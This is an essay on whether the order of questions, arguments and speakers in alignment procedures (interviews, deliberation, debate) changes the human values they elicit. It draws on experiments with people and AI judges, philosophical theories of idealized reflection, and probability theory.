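# Does the order of considerations change the values that deliberation, debate and elicitation bring out?

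## Where order enters a procedure for learning human values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with the intentions or values of the people they affect. Nobody can write those values down in enough detail to program them in, so several proposals would have a developer learn them from people by interviewing them, having them deliberate in groups, or asking them to judge debates. In each case, people encounter the facts, arguments, cases and questions that bear on a judgment (considerations, for short) in some order. If the same considerations in a different order would have led the same people to different answers, then what the developer learned partly reflects the procedure rather than the people.

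### Why a developer might not want first answers

Developers commonly train language models on human judgments using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the language model to score well with that second model. A rater who finds an answer too long sends the same kind of signal as one who finds it cruel. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes the method for treating all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

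Quick answers may differ from considered ones by more than carelessness, so averaging many of them may not remove the difference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, with results that change with context, rather than consulting a finished list. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ran a trial with 500 Americans that fits this view. They asked what a chatbot should consider when a Christian girl writes that she is thinking about an abortion. Some people opened with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and a developer who stopped at the first message would have trained on that. Across the trial, follow-up questions about choices people had made in their own lives brought 97% of all participants to a specific statement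 of something they cared about. Those who began with an ideological answer were no less likely to say afterwards that the result expressed what mattered to them.

The case for reflection rests on the claim that people form their answers as they reflect, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. Anything that shapes the interaction, including the order of questions, can then shape the preferences too. Order should matter very little if an interview only uncovers values that people already have. The same worry applies to the most ambitious version of the idea, a proposal to extrapolate what humanity would wish for if it knew more and had thought for longer.

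### Three families of procedure

Elicitation means finding out what someone values by asking them, observing their choices or interviewing them, often through a series of questions to one person. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot ask the questions. It usually starts with what the person pays attention to when making a choice of the relevant kind. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If the person gets stuck, it can ask for a story about their own life or someone they admire. The chatbot records the result on a "values card". The participant then reads three short stories, each about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. Other versions are much simpler. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients per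 session, one pair at a time, and asked which patient should get the only available kidney.

Group deliberation lets people hear what others think before anyone records the group's view. Anthropic (2023) ran a limited version, asking about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for its chatbot. On Polis, an online platform, they could vote on existing rules or add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The company turned the result into a constitution of 75 principles for training a model. Participants only read one another's statements on a screen, and with about 34 votes each, they voted on a small fraction of them. In a citizens' assembly, people talk face to face, often for days. Language models can also replace the participants. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no separate judge.

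In a judged debate, two sides argue for opposed answers and a separate judge decides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, based their debates on detective stories and gave each debate six speeches. Each side first describes the scene, picking facts that favour it without accusing anyone. Then each accuses its suspect, and finally each rebuts the other. The judge, who has not read the story, names the culprit after reading all six. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) run for three rounds, and the instructions forbid either debater to concede. Researchers use such designs in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend under attack than a false one. Liu and colleagues chose detective stories partly because each has a known solution, so they could count how often judges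 got it right. Questions about values have no known solution to check against, so if two orders produce different verdicts, the experimenter cannot look up which one was wrong.

### Four ways for order to get in

The most familiar place where order enters is the sequence of questions in a survey or interview. An earlier question can bring a principle to mind, or set a precedent that the person then feels bound to follow. *Preference Construction* (2025), which presents a method for modelling people's preferences interactively, treats it as settled that the selection and order of questions significantly affect the outcome. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives an example in which Alice can rank a list by choosing between pairs, such as an apple and a banana, or by ordering the whole list at once. A fully rational Alice would give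 the same ranking both ways, but real people very probably would not, partly because they favour the first and last items on a list.

Reading order is the sequence in which someone reads finished arguments, whose wording stays the same when their positions change. Psychologists call the effect primacy when what comes first has more influence, and recency when what comes last does. Reading order matters when a judge compares two essays, and when a language model summarizes what thousands of citizens wrote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that such summaries depend on the order of the contributions.

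Speaking order changes what participants say, because later speakers have heard the earlier ones. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this with teams of one stronger and two weaker language models, which answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds and settled the answer by majority vote. They varied only the strong model's place in the speaking order. In debates where the two sides began with different answers and the team ended up with one of them, the strong model's answer prevailed 79.84% of the time when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment that rearranged finished viewpoints within a fixed text, in which later positions had more influence. Speaking order and text order can therefore have opposite effects, and correcting for one may not correct for the other. A group can avoid speaking order within a round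 by having everyone answer at once. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares that synchronous format with a round-robin in which models answer in turn.

Order also enters through adaptive questioning, where each answer determines the next question. *VISTA* (2026) describes software that infers a user's values from a few survey answers. After every reply, it updates its estimate of the person and asks the remaining question that it calculates would give the most information about the answers it is meant to predict. Some users therefore get more questions than others. The interview by Klingefjord and colleagues is also partly adaptive, because each person reads the three stories closest in theme to the value they have just stated. Adaptive questioning saves people time, but a slightly different first answer can lead to different questions for the same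 person, so two runs may cover different considerations.

### Order effects, path dependence and order invariance

It helps to write a procedure as a function. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the considerations, and let $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the output once a person, group or judge has met them in that sequence. The output could be a verdict, a ranking or a number. The procedure is order-invariant if

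$$f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)}) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for every permutation $\pi$, that is, for every way of rearranging the same inputs. Counting a fixed pile of ballots is order-invariant. An order effect is a difference in answers that comes from presenting the same considerations in another sequence, and a single permutation that changes the output is enough to break invariance.

The number of permutations grows fast, from 6 for three considerations to more than 3.6 million for ten. An experiment that compares two orders and finds no difference has therefore checked very little of the condition. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) ran a team of three language models in all six speaking orders. (The inputs here are the speakers, since the arguments change with the order.) On one set of exam questions, accuracy ranged from 48% to 78%, so the best and worst orders gave different answers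 to at least 30% of the questions. Adaptive questioning fits the definition less well, because the inputs are not fixed in advance and there may be no common set to permute. In that case, one can compare different opening questions.

Only some order effects disappear by the end of the procedure. Suppose an interviewer asks a participant, Ines, to rate from 0 to 100 how much she agrees that patients with young children should have priority for a kidney. She starts at 50. Consideration A, that the children may lose a parent, raises her rating. Consideration B, that a childless patient who has waited longer would lose their place in the queue, lowers it.

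In the first version of the story, A always adds 20 points and B always subtracts 30. In the second version, whichever consideration she hears later moves her only half as far, because she already has a view by then and interprets the later one based on that view.

| | Order | Start | After the first | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference fades | A, then B | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| | B, then A | 50 | 20 | 40 |
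| Difference lasts | A, then B | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| | B, then A | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Halfway through, the two orders produce scores 50 points apart in both versions, so an interviewer who stopped there could not tell which version it was. Only the second version shows path dependence, an order effect that remains after Ines has heard every consideration. If the developer counts any score above 50 as support, Ines ends the second version supporting the policy in one order and opposing it in the other, although she has heard the same considerations.

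### How researchers measure order effects

Ines can hear A for the first time only once, so experimenters who work with people usually assign them at random to one order or the other and compare the groups. If 60% support the policy in the A-first group and 50% in the B-first group, random assignment makes it unlikely that the ten-point gap comes from some other difference between the groups. A design can easily lose this protection. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the side that speaks first always argues for the real culprit in two stories and for an innocent suspect in the other two. A difference between the two pairs of stories could therefore come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves.

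With an AI judge, a researcher can start afresh and show the same pair of texts in the opposite order. The reversal rate is the share of cases in which this changes the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports this rate for four AI judges, each of which saw 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. When judges may also answer "equal", some pairs change from a winner to a tie, which the paper counts separately from strict reversals.

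The gap and the reversal rate can be far apart. Let $p$ be the share of people who would support a policy only if they heard A first, and $q$ the share who would support it only if they heard B first. Everyone else answers the same either way. Then

$$\text{gap} = p - q, \qquad \text{reversal rate} = p + q.$$

With $p = q = 15\%$, the two groups show identical support, yet 30% of the people would have answered differently in the other order. The reversal rate is at least as large as the gap in support between the groups, but we can infer little from the gap about how much larger it is.

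Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found a similar pattern in JEV, a commercial model they used to compare pairs of survey answers. In one set of comparisons, the average pull towards one position was almost zero (0.003 on a probability scale), but 8.5% of verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two answers. In another set, the model leaned slightly towards the second position (by 0.036), and 8.8% of verdicts changed. Nearly all the reversals in that set were close calls. None of the 12,103 verdicts to which JEV gave a probability above 95% changed, while 37% changed in the least confident group. Counterbalancing (using each order equally often) would cancel the lean in the average. That may be good enough for a developer who wants one policy for a whole population, but it does not help one who wants to know what Ines thinks.

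An answer that reverses when the order changes might have changed anyway, so researchers also need to measure how often answers change when the order stays the same. For JEV, repeating 493 requests from the second set unchanged gave a different winner in 1.4% of cases, compared with 8.8% after a swap, so most of the reversals after a swap come from order.

Other judges are noisier. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 comparisons 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most frequent verdict on the same comparison. If 14% of a judge's verdicts on each question differ from its most frequent verdict on that question, two runs picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), so the judge would show a reversal rate of about 24% even if order had no effect. Yagubyan's trials also shuffled which answer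 came first, so part of the noise may be an order effect.

People are not obviously steadier. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney comparisons twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder comparisons. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier followed smaller groups over as many as ten sessions. They found rates of 10 to 18% on comparisons where people disagree and, in their second study, 1% or less where nearly everyone agrees. Both teams swapped the patients' left and right positions and reshuffled the order of their features between repetitions, so these baselines include any effect of layout. In a randomised comparison, this noise affects both groups alike and mostly just makes the difference between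 them harder to detect. It is a serious problem for reversal rates, because if an experiment on hard moral questions found that 15% of people changed their verdict when the order changed, asking the question twice could by itself account for all of those changes.

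## Philosophical arguments about whether reflection has one endpoint

Suppose an experiment proved that Ines ends at 55 when she hears about the children first and at 30 when she hears about the waiting list first. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the two numbers. One might be a mistake, both might be legitimate endpoints, or perhaps neither deserves much weight. The choice depends on what reflection is supposed to achieve, which philosophers were debating decades before anyone wanted to train an AI on the results.

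### What a person would want with full information

On the simplest theory, whatever someone desires is good for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a counterexample: a person may want to take a strong drug because they don't know its long-term effects. The usual fix, called a full-information account, is to count only what the person would desire if they knew the relevant facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by crazy88 (a username) and a co-author, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

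Richard Brandt worked out a detailed version in 1979 and called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though he had no particular treatment in mind. A person repeatedly calls to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Only facts and logic may influence the desire. If it survives, Brandt counts it as rational.

These conditions cover repetition, vividness and timing, but they don't specify which consideration comes first. If Ines goes over both considerations fifty times, which one she met first may stop mattering. But it would still matter if the first one changed how she understood the second on every later pass.

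*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on the theory, separates two readings of the procedure, which differ on whether it makes desires rational or detects that they already are. On the "democratic" reading, a desire that survives for any reason at all is rational because it survived. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives only because the person recognizes that it was already rational. If a desire survives when the facts come in one order and fades when they come in another, the elite reading implies that one of the two runs went wrong, whereas the democratic reading implies that both worked and that the desire is rational after one and irrational after the other.

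Later versions treat the informed self as an adviser. On Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for someone is what their fully informed self would want them to want. This allows the two selves to want different things. For example, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look. The account doesn't solve the problem of order, because the adviser also learned things in some sequence, and two advisers who learned the same things in different sequences might give different advice.

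### Objections about how the information gets in

In 1988, David Velleman objected to Brandt that a fact has to reach a person in some form, such as a sentence, a picture or a story, and that the same fact can produce different desires in different forms. The fact itself doesn't determine which form is correct. Ines might react one way to a waiting time in days and another way to a letter from the patient who has been waiting. Velleman's objection is about form, but it also applies to order. Brandt could ask for the most vivid presentation, which at least sounds like a standard, but it is hard to say what the most vivid order would be.

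Don Loeb's 1995 objections are more practical. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reports two of them: that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that judgments about what is good for someone would keep changing as more information came in. Loeb also rejects the shortcut of stopping at the science of the person's own day, because what is good for people would then depend implausibly on when they lived. Stopping early matters for order because two people who do so may have covered different material. Even if they covered the same material, they might have stopped too early to tell whether the gap between the orders would close, as in the middle of Ines's interview.

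One can reply that a sufficiently powerful mind could easily learn everything. Loeb answers by appealing to the laws of human psychology, but Gwern is not persuaded, because physics allows many kinds of mind besides the human one. I think the reply has a problem that neither side fully avoids. The less the idealized mind resembles Ines's, the less obvious it is why its desires should determine what is good for her.

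Connie Rosati argued, also in 1995, that taking in the information changes the person who takes it in. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing an ice cream flavor with choosing how to live. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change your tastes. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or to ignore them for good is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, and normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they might have no independent personality left with which to prefer one. Shemmer summarizes the problem by saying that the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time.

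If nobody can occupy all the perspectives at the same time, the adviser has to take them in turn, and order matters. David Sobel made this point in 1994. According to crazy88 and a co-author, he starts by claiming that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. He then considers an idealized person who lives each life, forgets it, lives the next and gets all the memories back at the end.

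The amnesia stops earlier lives from affecting how the person experiences later ones, much as restarting an AI judge stops the first reading from affecting the second when it is shown the same texts in the opposite order. But the person still has to compare the lives once the memories return, and Sobel doubts that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view is enough to judge it properly. He adds that the process might drive the person insane.

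These objections are weaker against more modest theories. Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown the adviser to be impossible, and he points out that her arguments don't apply to any theory that requires only the knowledge a person is capable of having. Such a theory makes the adviser more human, but it may make order more important, since what Ines can understand next year could depend on what she reads this year. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, denies that one has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. If he is right, the adviser can learn facts about lives without living them, which removes Sobel's version of the problem and leaves only the effect of the order in which the adviser learns those facts.

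Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of those motivations. An ideal could in principle also affect the order in which someone wants to hear considerations. For example, someone who wants to be fair-minded may want to hear the other side before forming a view.

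The dispute continues. Zhuang (2025) argues against Railton's account in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that satisfying informed preferences is what welfare consists in, not just evidence of it. The older objections establish that "full information" doesn't specify the route by which someone becomes informed, but not that real people who took different routes would end up with very different values.

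### Coherent extrapolated volition and Fred's different futures

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted something an AI could act on. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

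In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks different "Everett branches" of Fred (versions of him in the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics describes) would probably write different AIs. They all start as the same man, so the differences come from what happens to him along the way. Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of these later Freds.

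Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together", and should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He uses "spread" for cases where an extrapolated volition becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, if Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread. Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, and from "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now.

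Yudkowsky argues that where spread makes humanity's course unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He writes that this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

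However, Fred's final values can depend on the order of considerations even when the AI finds no spread. If the AI simulates Fred's education with a single reading list in a fixed order, the simulated Fred reaches one predictable set of values, but the same books in another order might have led him to different ones. The AI would detect this divergence only if its designers had it try several orders. Yudkowsky seems to have intended something like this, since he says in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that the original proposal involved evaluating a spread of possibilities.

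The article develops one way to do that, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of a person who developed along different paths, and some of them form a parliament whose members vote and trade. crazy88 and the co-author admit that someone must choose the members carefully, because if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, random selection could leave the vote to versions who had gone mad. The parliament turns disagreement between paths into a single decision, but that decision depends on who its members are and on the voting rules.

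Yudkowsky's comment also suggests a more direct way to avoid the effects of order. An AI might be able to separate a person's basic values from their beliefs about the world, replace the beliefs with its own better ones and see what the person would then choose, so nobody would have to learn anything in sequence. He is less confident about Sobel's "ordering effect", which he calls much thornier territory, although he questions whether living a life makes someone the right judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him heroin.

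### Carlsmith's argument and the ways out

The replacement trick works only if values can be cleanly separated from beliefs, and in 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that in people they can't be. He contrasts humans with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers stored its goal of maximizing paperclips in one place. They could make Clippy as knowledgeable as they liked and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, so there is no single place to check. On the view Carlsmith examines, reflection has to form a coherent set of values from this mixture, and the person should value whatever the right kind of reflection produces.

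The order in which people encounter considerations may change the values they reach through reflection. Someone who reads a certain novel early may end up with very different values from someone who reads it late, even if both eventually read all the same books. We can't check their values against an independent right answer, as we could with two answers to an arithmetic problem, because the result of reflection is supposed to be what makes an answer right.

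Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert her may regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would regard it as an insight. The example can be extended to include order. If she read the book after ten years of volunteering, it might leave her unmoved, but if she read it at eighteen, before volunteering, she might experience those years as a waste of time.

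Carlsmith infers that idealized reflection might be this sensitive because ordinary values depend so much on whom people meet and what they happen to read. That is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but ordinary people never get near full information, and some of their differences might disappear if they did. Experiments on moral judgment can test for order effects over minutes or weeks, which is far shorter than a lifetime of reading.

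One solution would be a privileged procedure, one that is correct regardless of what anybody thinks of it. Full information is the best candidate because someone who has it isn't missing any facts, but a person could reach it by learning those facts in any order. Carlsmith adds that if facts alone cannot determine what people should want, learning more of them will not resolve people's conflicts. A designer could treat all orders equally and combine the results, which is less arbitrary than picking one order. The designer would still have to choose how to combine them, and averaging an altruist with an egoist may produce values that neither would recognize as their own.

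Perhaps the person's actual attitudes can settle the matter. If Ines thinks people should hear both sides before answering, or should not hear emotional stories when they are exhausted, an interviewer can respect that. This seems to me the most useful route in practice, because it rules out some orders for reasons Ines herself accepts.

Relying on people's own views about how to reflect won't usually narrow the options down to one. Most people have no view about whether to consider the children or the waiting list first, and Carlsmith suspects that such views may themselves vary with the weather, people's breakfast or the order of their reading. The approach also makes those views immune from criticism, even though people sometimes abandon a method of reflection because they dislike where it leads.

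Appealing to the attitudes Ines would have after idealized reflection is circular, because the question was which reflection to use. Carlsmith considers requiring only that whoever comes out of a procedure approve of having gone through it, and he finds this far too easy to satisfy. The Ines who ends at 55 may say that the children were the natural place to start, and the Ines who ends at 30 may say the same about the queue. A harder test would show each of them the other's path. If both then said that the order leading to 30 was the fairer way to consider the question, that would be some reason to prefer it, but if each stood by her own order, the test would not settle which one to use.

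The order of considerations would matter much less if different paths converged, and maybe people who avoid obvious missteps do end up with about the same values, whatever they read first. This is partly an empirical claim, and nobody has tested it for anything like full information. Even perfect convergence would leave a doubt, because Carlsmith can imagine a seductive idea that wins over every version of him on the way to full information. They would all agree, but for a reason he might now regard as a disaster.

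Finally, one can tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference, and similarly, hardly any of Carlsmith's idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Tolerance is enough when the idealized selves agree on the decision, but not for a hospital with one kidney and two patients, or for a developer whose model has to give some answer when a user asks which patient should get it.

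Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may choose to follow or ignore. Their advice is useful, but the person still has to decide, and some of those decisions create values instead of discovering them. This view is coherent as advice to an individual, but it is less helpful to a developer, who has to decide for other people which of their possible selves to consult.

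### Whether path dependence is a defect

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If the two versions of Ines contradict each other about such a claim, at least one of them is wrong. They disagree because they heard the same considerations in a different order, and that order has no bearing on whether patients with children should have priority.

*Against utilitarianism* quotes a passage from David Enoch's 2005 paper that gives realists another argument. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Enoch asks why people who think that attitudes create values should care whether those attitudes come from ideal conditions. A realist can answer that ideal conditions make attitudes more accurate,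 and that if attitudes formed under those conditions still conflict, at least one is mistaken, as when two well-charged watches disagree.

Realists can accept that some divergences involve no error. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Similarly, a realist can accept that two careers are equally good for someone and that the order in which they heard about them decided which one they took. Realism implies that at least one endpoint is wrong only when the endpoints are contradictory answers to the same question. Path dependence is also weak evidence against realism, because order can sway people even on questions that have known answers, such as who committed a crime.

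If ordinary errors cause path dependence, correcting them should reduce it. An experimenter could give two groups the same considerations in different orders, let people take notes, reread everything and come back after a night's sleep, and then see whether the groups move closer together. The experimenter could also check whether the people least affected by order on factual questions are least affected on moral ones. If a large gap remained after these corrections, a realist could still blame some undetected error, but would have less reason to expect that anyone could find and fix it.

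Constructivists think that people make their values, at least in part, by reflecting. They can point out that everybody already accepts a lot of path dependence. A woman who loves her hometown would have loved a different town if she had grown up there, and few people would say that she has therefore made a mistake. Constructivists can also answer Enoch by saying that once people have all the information, nothing in the world could show them they had missed something, and the rest is up to them. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this answer. On this view, the two versions of Ines might simply be two people she could have become.

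That defence holds only if Ines creates her values herself. If a company chose the order of the questions, and she didn't know that another order would have led her to a different answer, then the company made part of the choice. The hometown comparison also fits the typical interview poorly, because attachment to a place grows over years and shapes a life, while Ines may have moved 25 points in ten minutes and forgotten about it within days.

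Researchers could tell participants afterwards where the other order tends to lead, and ask whether they stand by their answers then and a month later. If participants abandon their answers on learning this, the answers look more like artefacts of the order than like self-creation. If they keep their answers, that is weaker evidence for self-creation, because people may endorse whatever they ended up with. Letting participants choose or veto an order before they know which conclusion it favours would be more informative. These tests could show whether participants played much of a part in creating their values, but not that self-created values are as good as any others.

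A third view is that we should trust only the values that most paths of reflection share. A realist can accept this because agreement between people who took different paths is some evidence of truth, and a constructivist can accept it because the person would have held these values on most paths anyway. Yudkowsky's greater caution about "yes" than about "no" fits this view. When informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, a commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests treating the lives as incomparable, and does not see this as a problem for the theory.

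It is difficult to say what counts as "most" paths. Counting every possible order equally gives a lot of weight to reading lists that no one would ever follow, while weighting paths by how likely they are favors whatever already dominates schools and newspapers. The two methods could produce different majorities. The paths also share a starting point, so they may share its prejudices. Leaving options open is sometimes impossible. For example, if nobody changes the rule for allocating kidneys, the existing rule still determines who gets them.

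The relevant observation here is how much agreement remains across many orders. Suppose a verdict changes in 5% of all possible orders. A researcher who tries 20 orders at random has about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of never seeing it change. Nobody can run even that experiment on Ines herself. Researchers can compare large groups to learn about populations, or they can run simulated versions of Ines, from which they can learn about her only as far as the simulations respond to order as she would.

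## Mathematical conditions for order to make no difference

A proof can cover every order of any number of considerations, which no experiment can do, but it applies only to a person or group that follows a stated rule exactly. Real people rarely do, but the proofs show which conditions must fail for order to matter, and a developer can often check those conditions.

### One person weighing evidence

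Suppose Ines wants to know whether a rule giving parents priority would discourage people from donating kidneys. She thinks it is as likely as not, so her odds are 1:1. She then reads a survey whose result is four times as likely if the rule discourages donors as if it doesn't. The survey's likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and she multiplies her odds by it, following Bayes' theorem, the standard way to revise probabilities. She also reads figures from a hospital that tried the rule, and these are half as likely if the rule discourages donors as if it doesn't.

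$$\text{survey first: } 1 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{hospital first: } 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$$

After reading one document, she is at 80% in one order and 33% in the other. After reading both, her odds are 2:1 in either order, a probability of about 67%.

The two documents don't have to be independent. If the survey included donors from the same hospital, whichever document she reads second partly repeats what she already knows, and its likelihood ratio has to allow for that. Say the survey alone has a ratio of 4, the hospital figures alone have a ratio of 2, and the two together have a ratio of only 5. Starting with the survey, Ines multiplies by 4 and then by 1.25. Starting with the hospital, she multiplies by 2 and then by 2.5. The steps differ and the product is the same, because for any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$,

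$$P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H, E_1) = P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_2 \mid H)\,P(E_1 \mid H, E_2).$$

So someone can reason well even if a consideration moves them less when it comes second. But under Bayes' theorem, they should reach the same final position in either order, and Ines doesn't, since her interview takes her to 55 in one order and 30 in the other.

This guarantee holds only if the reasoner remembers everything and gives each item the same weight wherever it comes in the order. Psychologists' belief-adjustment model describes people who instead revise a running estimate after each item. There must also be a fixed fact to learn about, such as whether the rule discourages donors. Whether parents *should* have priority is also such a fact if moral realists are right. But if Ines partly creates her values by reflecting, a consideration may change what she cares about instead of informing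 her about it, and Bayes' theorem doesn't constrain such changes.

### Evidence that leaves people unsure

Often people come away from a conversation a bit more confident of something without having learned it for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these cases. The input is a new probability $q$ for some claim $E$, and the reasoner then adjusts every other belief $H$ to match:

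$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,q + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,(1-q).$$

Let $E$ be the claim that the hospital collected its figures properly. If one conversation moves Ines's probability for $E$ to 0.7 and another then moves it to 0.4, she ends at 0.4. If the conversations happen in the reverse order, she ends at 0.7, because each conversation replaces the probability set by the one before. The order also affects her probabilities for claims that depend on $E$. If she would give $H$ a probability of 0.9 with good figures and 0.2 with bad ones, she ends at 0.48 for $H$ in the first order and 0.69 in the reverse order.

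Some philosophers considered this a serious defect in Jeffrey's rule. In 1978 Hartry Field worked out how to avoid it, and Wagner argues in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* that the concern was never justified. On his account, people learn the same thing from two experiences when both multiply their odds by the same amount, not when both leave them with the same probability. This multiplier, the new odds divided by the old odds, is called a Bayes factor.

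Suppose Ines starts at 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies her odds by 7/3, while moving from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies them by 7/2. The conversation that "moved her to 0.7" therefore had to be more persuasive when it came second, so the two orders did not contain the same evidence. If the factors instead stay the same as in the original order, 7/3 (from 0.5 to 0.7) and 2/7 (from 0.7 to 0.4), then reversing them takes her down to about 0.22 and back up to 0.4, where she ended before.

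This fixes the arithmetic, but someone still has to find the factors. An interviewer who records only that Ines was at 70 after one story and at 40 after another can't work out each story's factor without also knowing her rating just before it. The interviewer also can't simply attach a factor to a story and reuse it whenever the story comes up. If Ines heard the same conversation five times and multiplied her odds by 7/3 each time, she would go from 0.5 to about 0.99, even though she learned nothing after the first hearing.

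Other people's opinions raise the same problem. If Ines gives a claim 40% and a columnist gives it 80%, she might average the two and move to 60%. Suppose a second columnist gives it 20%. If she reads the 80% column first, she goes from 40% to 60% and back to 40%, but if she reads the 20% column first, she goes to 30% and then 55%. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, think it obvious that the reading order shouldn't matter, since the total information is the same. They prove that, on some neutral assumptions, multiplying the odds is the only way of combining two probabilities that makes Jeffrey's rule independent of order. Ines's 40% and the first columnist's 80% then combine to about 73%, and the second columnist's 20% brings her back to 40%, which is also where she ends up if she reads them in reverse.

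Multiplying odds can count the same evidence twice. Two people who both start at 80% and multiply their odds arrive at 94%, which makes sense if each has separate evidence but very little sense if they both read the same newspaper. Ines could also remove the order effect by remembering all three opinions and averaging them equally, which gives about 47% in any order. Splitting the difference depends on order because she keeps only a running figure, without tracking how many opinions went into it.

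### When the order is itself evidence

Sometimes a reasoner ought to respond to order. A fever that starts before a patient takes a drug is different evidence from one that starts afterwards, so a doctor would be mistaken to treat the two sequences alike, even though they contain the same events.

Order can also be evidence about the person who chose it. If Ines knows that an advocate for parents chose the order, and the advocate opens with a feeble argument, she can reasonably suspect that the later ones are no better. She has no reason to infer anything from the order if she knows that a coin decided it. Participants in an experiment who don't know that the order is random may assume that the interviewer put the important question first, and their answers could then differ between orders without any failure of reasoning. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by telling participants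 that the order is random.

### Choosing from a set of options

Many procedures never ask for a probability. They ask people to choose, and they break a long list into smaller choices. Plott (1973) studied a condition called path independence that applies here. Write $C(S)$ for whatever someone chooses from a set of options $S$. Path independence requires that for any sets $A$ and $B$,

$$C(A \cup B) = C\big(C(A) \cup C(B)\big).$$

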